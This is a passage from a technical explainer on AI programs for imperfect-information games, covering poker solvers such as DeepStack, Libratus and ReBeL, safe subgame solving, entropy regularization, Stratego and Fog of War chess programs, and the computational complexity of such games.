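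### Bayes' rule in Kuhn poker

Kuhn's three-card game is small enough to show all the probabilities. In one equilibrium, the first player bets a third of the time with the jack, never with the queen and always with the king. By Bayes' rule, a bet then means a jack 25 per cent of the time and a king 75 per cent, as found earlier. If the first player had announced a strategy of never bluffing with the jack, the same bet would mean a king for certain. The table gives the complete public probabilities in both cases, in per cent.

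| First player's announcement | What happens | First player's card: J, Q, K | Second player's card: J, Q, K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | cards dealt | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| Bluffs a third of the time | bets | 25, 0, 75 | 37.5, 50, 12.5 |
| Bluffs a third of the time | checks | 40, 60, 0 | 30, 20, 50 |
| Never bluffs | bets | 0, 0, 100 | 50, 50, 0 |
| Never bluffs | checks | 50, 50, 0 | 25, 25, 50 |

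The first player's bet changes the probabilities of the cards the second player might hold, even before the second player acts, because both cards come from the same deck. The bet makes it likely that the first player has the king, so the second player probably doesn't.

With public belief states, a player can look ahead again. Suppose the first player always bets with the king, always checks with the queen, and chooses only b, the announced probability of betting with the jack. Each choice of b leads to different public beliefs, and the rest of the game then has a definite value if both sides play as well as possible.

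| b | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player's average result, in chips | −1/9 | −1/12 | −1/18 | −1/9 | −5/18 |

The best choice is b = 1/3, which gives −1/18, the same value as the indifference conditions gave. The method also works for the version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes. Looking one move ahead failed there because the positions after rock, paper and scissors all had a value of zero. In the announced game, the first player chooses among mixtures instead. Announcing 50 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 10 per cent scissors leads to a position worth −0.3, while announcing 40, 40 and 20 leads to one worth 0, so the search can distinguish them.

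### Which results carry back to real poker

Brown and colleagues call the ordinary game and the referee game "strategically identical", assuming that all players' strategies are common knowledge. Garrido-Merchán's monograph of November 2026 repeats this and adds that an equilibrium of the rewritten game induces an equilibrium of the original. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) had already proved that the second claim is wrong without a further condition.

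The equivalence partly holds. Sokota and colleagues prove that the two games have the same value, and that an equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium of the announced game if players ignore the announcements. The first announcement in any equilibrium of the announced game also belongs to some equilibrium of the original, but the same is not guaranteed for players who act later.

In the modified rock-paper-scissors, the first player announces a mixture of 40 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Every reply to this mixture earns zero on average, so the second player can answer with paper every time. This pair of strategies is an equilibrium of the announced game because the first player has already announced the mixture and can't take advantage of the constant paper. In the real game, nobody announces a strategy, and an opponent who expects paper plays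 scissors and wins two points every round, the most anyone can win.

Sokota and colleagues also give a game in which both players' strategies fail completely. Red secretly decides whether a round of matching pennies will be fair or rigged. Without knowing which, Blue either withdraws, which ends the game at zero, or picks heads or tails. Red then picks a side without seeing Blue's choice. In a rigged round, Red always wins one unit. In a fair round, Blue wins if the sides match and Red wins if they differ. Blue's only equilibrium strategy in the real game is to withdraw.

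In the announced game, Blue would withdraw on hearing that the round was rigged, so Red may as well announce a fair one. Blue can then safely play and pick each side half the time. After hearing this, Red loses nothing by always picking heads. Neither player can do better by announcing something else. But if they use these strategies in the real game, Blue always loses when Red rigs the round instead, and Red always loses when Blue switches to always picking heads.

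Sokota and colleagues explain that players who move later in the announced game can "slack off" without losing value, because the earlier player can no longer change strategy to punish them. In Kuhn poker, for example, a second player with the queen who faces the equilibrium bet loses one chip on average whether they fold or call, so in the announced game they can fold every time. In real poker, the first player could then bluff with every jack, and the second player would go from winning 1/18 of a chip per hand to losing 1/18.

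Slacking off does no harm among partners, who don't want to punish each other. For example, if two players both win when their coins match, and the first announces heads, the second picks heads. Nayyar and colleagues showed in 2013 that announcing strategies turns a cooperative game into a problem for a single decision-maker, and that the best solutions to that problem also work in the original game. The difficulty therefore comes from combining hidden information with opposed interests. Researchers have found three ways around it.

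### Limits from the opponent's alternatives

A program that recalculates its strategy mid-hand needs a starting belief. The obvious choice is the public belief state that would arise if both players had followed a precomputed strategy, called a blueprint. Researchers call using this belief unsafe search, and *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a game called Coin Toss to show why.

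Suppose a fair coin is flipped and only the first player sees it. That player can sell the coin or play on. Selling earns $0.50 if the coin shows heads and loses $0.50 if it shows tails. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses the side, winning $1 from the first player if correct and losing $1 if wrong. The second player should guess heads 25 per cent of the time, which makes the first player indifferent between selling and playing on with either side, and gives the first player an average of zero. If the two selling prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads 75 per cent of the time. The right strategy for guessing depends on the selling prices even when the first player doesn't sell, so the part of the game after "play" can't be solved on its own.

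Suppose that in the blueprint the first player plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. When the first player plays, the coin is therefore heads 60 per cent of the time. A program that assumes these odds guesses heads every time. The first player can then sell with heads and play with tails, earning $0.75 on average. The blueprint guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and pointlessly forfeits the other quarter, but it would have lost only $0.50 on average to the best possible opponent.

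Safe search recalculates part of the game without making the overall strategy more exploitable. Burch, Johanson and Bowling introduced a method called re-solving in 2014. It adds a decision at the start of that part, where the opponent either enters or takes a fixed payment equal to what their hand could earn against the blueprint. In Coin Toss the payments are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If the program guesses heads with probability h and never forfeits, an opponent who enters earns 1 − 2h with heads and 2h − 1 with tails. For neither amount to exceed its payment, h must be between 1/2 and 3/4. The best possible opponent then earns between $0.25 and $0.50 on average, never more than against the blueprint.

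The same device removes the slack in the modified rock-paper-scissors. Each of the first player's choices is worth zero in equilibrium, so the second player must hold rock, paper and scissors to at most zero each. If r, p and s are the second player's probabilities, this requires

p ≥ 2s, r ≤ 2s and p ≤ r,

which only 40, 40 and 20 per cent satisfy. Always playing paper would break the limit for scissors.

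But in Coin Toss, the limits still exclude the best answer, h = 1/4. Brown and Sandholm's Reach subgame solving also takes into account what the opponent gave up earlier. An opponent who plays on with heads has turned down $0.50 from selling, so the program can let that opponent earn up to $0.50, instead of $0, without making playing on more profitable than selling. This widens the range enough to include 1/4. If the program will recalculate several parts of the game, it has to divide this allowance among them, or the total could exceed what the opponent gave up.

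*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes additions such as letting the opponent hypothetically choose any earlier strategy, and notes that in experiments the solutions often improve on the blueprint. A range of strategies may satisfy the limits, as in Coin Toss, so the choice among them also matters. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) makes this choice using refinements, which are stricter criteria for picking among equilibria.

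### DeepStack, Libratus and Student of Games

DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) re-solves the game every time it has to act, and it needs to remember only two lists between decisions. The first is the probability that it holds each possible hand, given its own play so far. The second is an upper limit on what the opponent can expect to win with each possible hand. DeepStack doesn't have to interpret the opponent's bets, because an opponent's action changes neither list.

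Calculating to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the betting round and uses a neural network to estimate what comes after. In Go, such a network takes a position and returns one number, but DeepStack's takes the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of each player's possible hands, and returns a value for each of those hands. It has to run again in every iteration of CFR because the probabilities change each time. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random situations from the third betting round and another on a million from the second.

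The method comes with a guarantee. If the network's errors are below ε and each calculation runs T rounds of CFR, the exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. This bound doesn't cover the version that played people. To answer within five seconds on one graphics card, DeepStack considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and betting everything, which cut the calculation to about 10 million decision points.

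In late 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 self-described professional poker players. It won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Eleven players finished the 3,000 hands the organizers had asked for. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, and the best of the eleven lost an estimated 70 thousandths per hand.

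Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against a program that uses a strategy's probabilities to search for simple ways to exploit it. The program could win more than three big blinds per hand from three leading programs that relied on abstraction, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand, but it found no way to beat DeepStack. The test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so DeepStack may have weaknesses that a stronger opponent could find.

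Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a blueprint for the first two betting rounds and safe search from the third round on. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* explains that earlier safe methods were too cautious in practice because they used upper limits on the opponent's values, whereas Libratus uses estimates. If those estimates are off by at most Δ, its exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the recalculated parts. When an opponent bets an amount that the blueprint doesn't include, Libratus solves a new game that includes it. A third component repairs the blueprint overnight by adding the bet sizes that opponents have used most often and that are furthest from those already in it.

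In January 2017, the program Libratus played four leading specialists in heads-up no-limit hold'em for 20 days. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus* that the program won by 0.147 big blinds per hand over 120,000 hands and beat each of the four individually. The project used about 25 million core hours, roughly half of them for experiments and evaluation.

Student of Games uses one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. In chess or Go, a public belief state contains a single position with probability 1, so the method needs no special case for them. The algorithm combines re-solving, a search tree that grows towards the most relevant continuations, as AlphaGo's does, and networks that learn from self-play. Schmid and colleagues also tested it on Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose location they rarely see. It won 55 per cent of its games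 against the strongest existing program, which used determinization and searched 10 million simulated continuations per move.

This generality comes with weaker play in Go. A version of Student of Games that used 16,000 simulations per move won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which used 8,000. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's kind of search when nothing is hidden.

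### Stopping at a random round

ReBeL, which Brown and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020, avoids explicit limits on the opponent's values. It runs CFR on the next part of the game, picks one of the CFR iterations at random, and continues as if both players were using their strategies from that iteration.

The modified rock-paper-scissors shows why this helps. Suppose a long calculation for the first player ends at 40.01 per cent rock, 40 per cent paper and 19.99 per cent scissors. Paper is now the second player's best reply by a tiny margin, so unsafe search always plays it, and an opponent who knows the algorithm plays scissors. ReBeL picks a round at random, so its beliefs vary. Different beliefs lead it to different moves, and on average it plays rock, paper and scissors approximately 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the time. An opponent who knows the algorithm still can't predict the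 choice, because the random number stays secret. Brown and colleagues prove that ReBeL approximates an equilibrium on average if its value network is accurate and each search runs for enough rounds.

ReBeL learns its values from public belief states that come up when it plays against itself. Brown and colleagues compare training on random situations, as DeepStack did, to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones. In their experiment on a simplified form of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs failed to learn anything useful, while one trained through self-play came close to equilibrium.

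ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus, and won an average of 0.165 big blinds per hand.

| Program | Opponent | Hands | Margin, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 |
| Libratus | four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 ± 39 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 ± 69 |
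| Student of Games | Slumbot, a poker program | 3.1 million | 7 ± 3 |

The ranges for Libratus and ReBeL are one standard deviation, and the range for Student of Games is a 95 per cent confidence interval. ReBeL's win over Kim is about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, which is good evidence that it was the better player but weak evidence that it is better than Libratus. Libratus beat Kim by 29 with a standard deviation of 78, so luck could easily account for the difference between the two margins. The margins also depend on the opponents. Against Slumbot, ReBeL won by 45 and Student of Games by 7.

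Sokota and colleagues list several drawbacks of ReBeL's method. After a search, the program must follow the resulting strategy to the end of the part of the game it searched before it can recalculate. It must also run the same number of rounds of calculation in a real game as it did in training, so extra thinking time doesn't help.

### Paying players to be unpredictable

Sokota and colleagues' own solution changes the payoffs slightly. Later players can slack off only because several replies are equally good. A small bonus for randomness leaves exactly one best reply in every situation. If a player chooses action a with probability π(a), the bonus is

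α · H, where H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

H, the entropy, is largest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is subtracted from the opponent's payoff, so the game remains zero-sum. Adding this bonus is called regularization. Perolat and colleagues proved in 2021 that for any α above zero, such a game has only one equilibrium. Sokota and colleagues prove that with these payoffs, the equilibrium of the announced game is also the equilibrium of the original game. Poker can therefore become a game of perfect information without losing its solutions, provided the payoffs are regularized in this way.

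In the modified rock-paper-scissors with α = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 41.3 per cent rock, 38.6 per cent paper and 20.1 per cent scissors. If the first player announces this mixture, the second player's only best reply is to play the same mixture, so always playing paper no longer works as well.

The bonus makes the answer slightly wrong for the original game, because 41.3, 38.6 and 20.1 are not 40, 40 and 20. Sokota and colleagues show that the exploitability is at most

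α · T · |log ε|,

where T is the number of moves in the game and ε is the smallest probability that a reference strategy gives to any action. With the entropy bonus, the reference strategy chooses all actions equally often. In this example T = 2 and ε = 1/3, so the bound is 0.1 × 2 × 1.1 = 0.22 points per round. The true figure is much smaller. The best reply to the mixture is rock, which wins about 0.017 points per round. With α = 0.01, the loss falls to about 0.0014. Since α can be as small as one likes, the answer can come as close to a true equilibrium as one likes.

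Regularization also makes the replies change smoothly. In ordinary matching pennies, a guesser should always call heads if it believes the probability of heads is 51 per cent, and always call tails if it believes the probability is 49 per cent, so a small error in the belief can reverse the strategy. With α = 0.1, the guesser calls heads about 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. Gradual changes like this are easier for neural networks to learn than sudden jumps.

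Sokota and colleagues tested the method on the modified rock-paper-scissors and on Kuhn poker. Without the bonus, the calculation reached an equilibrium of the announced rock-paper-scissors game, but the resulting strategy was highly exploitable in the real one. In both games, gradually reducing the bonus during the calculation brought the real exploitability to zero. These games are tiny, and a very small bonus might make larger ones hard to compute. Mohammadpour, Sokota and colleagues later applied the method to bigger problems in *Entropy regularized subgame solving sequential Bayesian games with public actions*, solving parts of Liar's Dice and heads-up hold'em on graphics processors between 10 and 100 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

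Programs that search from public belief states have to track a probability for every hand each player might hold. That is manageable in hold'em, but some games have far too many possibilities to list.

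## What happens when there is too much hidden information to track?

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible starting hands, so a program can store a probability for each in about five kilobytes. Stratego, a board game in which each player tries to capture the opponent's flag, has too many possible hidden arrangements for a program to do the same. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of the board, and the opponent can see where the pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the higher rank usually wins.

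Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put the number of possible arrangements at more than 10^33 in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. A public belief state would need a probability for each one. At four bytes per probability, it would take more than 10^19 times the 262 terabytes that an uncompressed solution of limit hold'em would have filled.

### Too little common knowledge

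A belief state has to cover the possible positions, what the opponent considers possible, what the opponent thinks the player considers possible, and so on. Tracking all of this is difficult even when a player can list the positions that fit what they have seen. Such a list is usually possible in Fog of War chess, a chess variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports that its program's list usually holds no more than a million positions.

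In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player holds the jack and the second holds the queen. The second player can't rule out that the first holds the king, and a first player with the king couldn't rule out that the second holds the jack. Continuing this chain of possibilities eventually reaches all six possible deals. The set of all states the chain can reach is called the common-knowledge set, and the search methods behind Libratus and similar poker programs start from it. In heads-up hold'em, the set has at most 1,326 × 1,225 members, or about 1.6 million pairs of hands.

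This set stays small in poker because everyone sees the bets and the shared cards. In Fog of War chess, players usually can't see each other's moves, and they often don't know which of their own pieces the opponent can see. Almost nothing is public, so there is little to define a public state with. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each after two moves by both sides, that look completely different but are connected by a chain of nine steps. If one is the true position, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on for eight levels, that the other is not. This fails at the ninth level, so the fact is not common knowledge.

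Zhang and Sandholm also calculate how large the set can get. Suppose both sides advance all their pawns two squares and then shuffle their other pieces around the 24 squares of their first three rows. Each bishop has 12 squares of its own colour, and the king, queen, knights and rooks share the remaining 22, which gives

12 × 12 × (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / 4 ≈ 2 × 10^9

arrangements for one player. The division by 4 is there because the two knights are interchangeable, and so are the two rooks. Neither player can see the other's arrangement, so the common-knowledge set contains the square of this number, about 4 × 10^18 positions.

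DeepNash, the first strong Stratego program, avoided the problem by relying entirely on a network trained through self-play, with no search. DeepMind (2022) considered game tree search impractical at Stratego's scale.

### Ataraxos: training by self-play

Ataraxos, the program that Sokota and colleagues built for Stratego, searches without writing out a belief state. It uses three neural networks. A setup network arranges the pieces at the start. A move network gives a probability for each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A belief network generates guesses about the opponent's hidden pieces.

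The setup and move networks learn by playing against themselves. After each batch of games, an update raises the probability of choices that turned out better than expected. With hidden information, this process can cycle. In matching pennies, if the hider chooses heads too often, the guesser learns to call heads, the hider switches to tails, and the guesser follows. When each update is large, both players keep overshooting the even split between heads and tails.

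Sokota and colleagues control this by reducing two settings together: the strength of regularization, here a penalty for straying from random play, and the size of each update. Early in training, a strong penalty damps the cycles, so the networks can safely change in large steps. The penalty has to weaken later because it distorts the game's solution, and the steps have to shrink with it to keep the learning stable. Over about 42,000 rounds of training, the move network's penalty weight fell from 0.05 to 0.002 and its learning rate, which sets the step size, from 10^−4 to 5 × 10^−6. When they reduced the penalty too quickly, the network improved fast at first but then stopped randomizing enough and often became easy to exploit.

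The belief network, which has 57 million parameters, learns from games that the finished networks play against each other. At each position, it receives only what the player to move knows and learns to predict the true types of the opponent's hidden pieces, which the simulator supplies. It predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so placing the only marshal on one square affects its predictions for the remaining squares. It can therefore generate likely arrangements without listing all the possible ones, of which there are more than 10^33.

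### Ataraxos: one more update at the current move

When it is Ataraxos's turn, the program does the following:

1. The belief network generates about 1,000/n arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, where n is the number of legal moves. With 25 legal moves, it generates about 40.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, the program makes the move and lets the move network play both sides for another 39 moves. This produces about 1,000 simulated continuations.
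3. The move network estimates the result at the end of each continuation, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The average for move m is q(m).
4. The program treats these averages as if they had come from training, makes one more learning update for the current position only, and draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

Let π(m) be the move network's probability for move m, and ρ(m) the probability under random play. The new probability of m is proportional to

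[e^q(m) · ρ(m)^α · π(m)^β]^(1/(α+β)),

with α = 0.002 and β = 0.02. Suppose there are two moves that both the network and random play treat as equally likely. If the simulations rate one of them 0.01 higher, the program plays it about 61 per cent of the time, and if they rate it 0.05 higher, about 91 per cent.

The factor with β keeps the program close to what it learned in training. Without it, an advantage of 0.01 would raise the probability to over 99 per cent. When Sokota and colleagues removed the factor, the program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, fell from 2218 to 1733. The move network without search scored 2095. They explain that an unrestrained search adapts to quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

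### What the simulated players can see

Like determinization, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces and plays out the game from each guess, but each simulated player chooses moves without knowing the other's hidden pieces. The simulator uses the full guessed arrangement to settle battles, while the move network receives only the view of the player whose turn it is. This includes that player's own pieces, the enemy pieces that battles have revealed, the last 32 moves, and a record of which pieces have threatened or fled from others. For each unrevealed enemy piece, the network also receives the probability of each type, calculated as if the opponent had arranged and moved the pieces at random.

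In the earlier game with the coin under a cup, determinization valued going on at 1 because the simulated player named the right side in every guessed world. A simulated player with Ataraxos's restrictions would have to call the coin without seeing it and would be right in half the guessed worlds. Going on would then be worth 0.5, so the program would correctly stop and take 0.6. The simulated opponent doesn't see Ataraxos's pieces either, so a bluff can succeed in the simulations. Players noticed that Ataraxos uses some bluffs that people consider far too risky.

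The guesses also depend on the opponent's behaviour. The belief network can learn from self-play that a piece that has run away from a weak attacker is unlikely to be strong. Its probabilities are correct only for an opponent who plays like Ataraxos, so this search, like unsafe search in poker, relies on an assumption about the opponent. Small updates limit the damage if the assumption is wrong. In one test, Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network with guesses that assumed random play, and the program's rating fell from 2218 to 2148, still higher than without search.

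### Ataraxos against people and other programs

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. In 2025 he played 20 games against the program Ataraxos over three weeks and won 1, drew 4 and lost 15. The organizers paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos took about 1.3 seconds per move on one graphics processor. If the games had been independent, a program evenly matched with Niemeijer would have had less than a 0.03 per cent chance of doing as well as Ataraxos did. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

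Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million, and it used over 30 times as many games. DeepMind reported that DeepNash reached the top three on Gravon, an online Stratego site, but Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had already left the site, whose final ranking for 2022 listed only 25 people. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, and Niemeijer was among those who beat it.

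The same design works in games with partners. In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to play cards in the right order, and they can see everyone's cards except their own. The best possible score is 25. The five-player game has more than 5 × 10^27 possible deals. Ataraxos set new records at every number of players, and its search helped most with five:

| Players | Average score without search | Average score with search | Perfect games without search | Perfect games with search |
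|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

Dou dizhu is a popular Chinese card game in which one player, the landlord, plays against two others, the peasants, and each side tries to run out of cards first. It has more than 3 × 10^24 possible deals. The program Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, previously the best, by an average of 0.199 points per deal over 10,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.015. Without search, its margin was 0.152. Search helped most when Ataraxos played the peasants, who must cooperate without seeing each other's cards.

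### Searching without common knowledge

Obscuro, Zhang and Sandholm's program for Fog of War chess, handles the missing common knowledge differently. It keeps a complete list of the positions that fit what it has seen, which is usually short enough for this to be practical. On each turn, it builds a game tree from its previous calculations and, if needed, adds random positions from the list until it has a few hundred. It then runs a version of CFR on the tree while adding moves where they seem to matter, and chooses its move from the resulting strategy.

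The tree leaves out most of the common-knowledge set. Obscuro keeps the positions it can't rule out, and those the opponent couldn't rule out if one of these were the true position. It drops everything further along the chain. In Kuhn poker, a second player with the queen who used this rule would keep the two deals in which the first player holds the jack or the king. The second player would also keep the deals in which the first player holds the jack and the second holds the king, or the reverse, but would drop the two in which the first player holds the queen.

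The shortcut does no harm in this example because the four remaining deals are the only ones involved in the indifference conditions, which determine how often the first player bluffs with the jack and the second player calls with the queen. In other games the dropped positions can matter, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their method has no safety guarantee. They argue that it often works in practice and that the standard alternatives would be far too slow.

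Obscuro simplifies the problem further by assuming that the opponent can see everything in the newly added positions, and by evaluating the ends of its tree with Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, as if both players could see the whole board. The errors of determinization can therefore return at the ends of the tree. Before that point, the program accounts for what each player knows, and it can bluff. In one game it captured a defended pawn with a bishop because the opponent could not tell whether White's queen was protecting the bishop, and might have lost a queen by recapturing.

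In August 2024, Obscuro beat the top-ranked player on chess.com by 16 games to 4. Two equally strong players would produce a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 1.2 per cent of the time. Obscuro also won 97 of 100 games against other players and scored 85 per cent over 1,000 games against the previous best program. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

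A single game is weak evidence of the quality of play because good players must take risks. In one of 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, White attacked the black king with its queen on the second move, and Black, who couldn't see the attack, lost the king immediately. Zhang and Sandholm think both sides' moves may well have been part of optimal play. A player who always guarded against this attack would give up something elsewhere, and an opponent who knew a player's fixed plan would in effect be playing ordinary chess.

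*Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model* (2025) uses search in games where the players' shared knowledge is consistent with more than 10^18 states. Its program won up to 80 per cent of games against a program that was trained with DeepNash's learning method and did not use search.

### Learning during play

Ataraxos makes only one update at each move, which limits how much it can gain from extra thinking time. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* describes a program that makes many updates per move. At each decision, it continues training a copy of its networks on games that start from the current situation. A separate network generates possible hidden states by producing a sequence of actions, including chance events, that could have led to what the player has seen. This network must also keep learning during play, because the likely hidden states change as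 the strategy changes.

The method also adapts safe search from poker. A small temporary network plays the part of an opponent who may either enter the recalculated part of the game or take a fixed payment. The paper also proves a limit on the damage that extra training can do without this device. If the original strategy's exploitability is ε, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and η is the weight of the penalty for leaving the original strategy, the new exploitability is at most

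ε + √(4ε/η),

provided that the method is applied to the whole game. With ε = 0.001 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.201, about 200 times the starting value, so the guarantee is weak unless the original strategy is already very close to equilibrium or the penalty is large.

In small games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, the extra training greatly improved weak strategies but sometimes made the best ones slightly worse. In Battleship, the program won more than 80 per cent of its games against opponents that didn't recalculate during play, while Ataraxos's single update helped only slightly. The program resets its networks after each game because changes made for one situation would otherwise worsen its play in others.

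### Noise from playing at random

Another 2026 paper, Fan and Farina's *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improves the training itself. A program that learns by self-play has to estimate each move's advantage, meaning how much better the move was than the player's average choice. The usual method, GAE, judges a move partly by what happened afterwards. Fan and Farina show why this works badly with hidden information. In matching pennies, suppose the hider chooses heads and the guesser then calls heads or tails at random. Choosing heads has an advantage of zero, but the hider always wins or loses one unit, so GAE in its simplest form estimates the advantage as 1 or −1, never 0.

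In a game like Go, this noise fades as the players settle on their best moves, but in poker it never goes away because the best strategy involves randomizing. To address this, Fan and Farina estimate the value of every action the next player might take and average these values, weighted by that player's probability of taking each action. In this example, the average is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, the correct value. The network that estimates the values has access to all the hidden information, but only during training.

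This change reduced exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with well-tuned versions of existing methods in three games with between 23 million and 52 million information sets. The resulting program played a million hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against Slumbot without searching during play, and won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win.

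### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players move armies around a grid at the same time, two moves per second. Each player sees only the area near their own territory, and the first to capture the opponent's base, called the general, wins. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, rewarding it only for winning. The program does not use search or a separate belief network.

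Over two months on the game's public ladder, the program won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 games and led all ten weekly rankings. It beat the two highest-rated people 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

Part of the network seems to track the hidden general. Straka and colleagues divided the board into 64 patches and measured which patch one component of the network weighted most heavily. After the two armies had met but before the general was visible, that patch contained the general on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. Nobody programmed the network to estimate the general's location. The measurement doesn't prove that the network uses this component to choose its moves.

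### Strong play without a measured error

These programs show that strong play doesn't require a written-out belief state. Nobody can calculate exploitability in a game as large as Stratego, so it is mostly unknown how close the programs are to equilibrium. The evidence for large games is match results, and in limit hold'em these failed to reveal serious weaknesses. Niemeijer's series is a better test than most because he had three weeks to find a flaw in a fixed strategy. But it shows only that one expert did not find a flaw he could reliably exploit in 20 games.

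Measurements in small games give some indirect support. According to MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists*, researchers long assumed that game-theoretic methods would clearly beat general-purpose learning methods when information is hidden. Straka and colleagues cite a large study of exploitability on standard test games in which a simple learning method with regularization did at least as well as CFR and other specialized methods once its settings were carefully tuned. Applying this result to games the size of Stratego would be an extrapolation.

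The learning methods also need an accurate simulator that is fast enough to play the many games they train on. Ataraxos played 208 billion moves in self-play and learned from about 50 billion of them. The Generals.io simulator can process over 40 million turns per second on one graphics processor. Straka and colleagues checked it by replaying 10,000 real games, and every square matched the official version on every turn. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems where people can build simulators like these. Accuracy matters especially for hidden information, because a belief network learns its probabilities entirely from simulated games. If the hidden facts follow different patterns in the simulator than in reality, the network will learn the wrong probabilities, and more training won't correct them.

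## How hard is the computation in theory?

Go on a 19-by-19 board and Texas hold'em with 52 cards are each a single finite game. Demaine and Hearn point out in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that a computer can, in theory, play any such game perfectly in constant time, because the work is enormous but fixed. Complexity theorists therefore study families of games that can vary in size, such as Go on an n-by-n board, and measure how the work grows with the length of the input.

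The results depend on whether the input is the whole game tree or only the rules and a position, which may be exponentially shorter. In Othello on an n-by-n board, a position takes n² symbols to write down, and a game lasts at most n² − 4 moves. If the players had just two options at each move, the tree would have 2^(n²−4) endings, or about 10^18 on the usual eight-by-eight board. An algorithm that takes time proportional to the size of the tree counts as fast if the input is the tree, but extremely slow if the input is the position.

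### When the input is the whole tree

Backward induction solves a game of perfect information by visiting each position once. For a two-player zero-sum game with hidden information, the sequence-form linear program can be solved in polynomial time if both players have perfect recall. Both problems are therefore in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The problem is much harder when players are forgetful. Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether a player without perfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Theorists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-hard problems.

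A small game shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The game starts with a randomly chosen clause, hidden from the player. The player then calls each of its three variables true or false, one at a time, and wins if the answers satisfy the clause. At each step the player sees only the name of the current variable and has forgotten the earlier ones. The answer for x therefore can't depend on the clause, and the player can be sure of winning only if one list of answers satisfies every clause. With 100 clauses the game tree has only 800 endings, but deciding whether such a list exists is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

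Koller and Megiddo also showed that a forgetful player's best behaviour strategy may need irrational numbers. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. The opponent has secretly picked one of three tests: both choices are left, the first is right, or the second is right. The player wins if the choices pass the test. If p and q are the probabilities of choosing left the first and second time, the chances of passing the three tests are pq, 1 − p and 1 − q respectively. The player does best by setting p = q and p² = 1 − p, which gives p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and wins at least 38.2 per cent of the time. If a game has perfect recall and whole-number payoffs, its linear program always has a solution in fractions, like the thirds in Kuhn poker.

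Forgetting matters in real games because two partners with separate hands are like a single player who looks at one hand, acts, and forgets it before looking at the other. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) studies the complexity of bridge for this reason.

### When the input is a position

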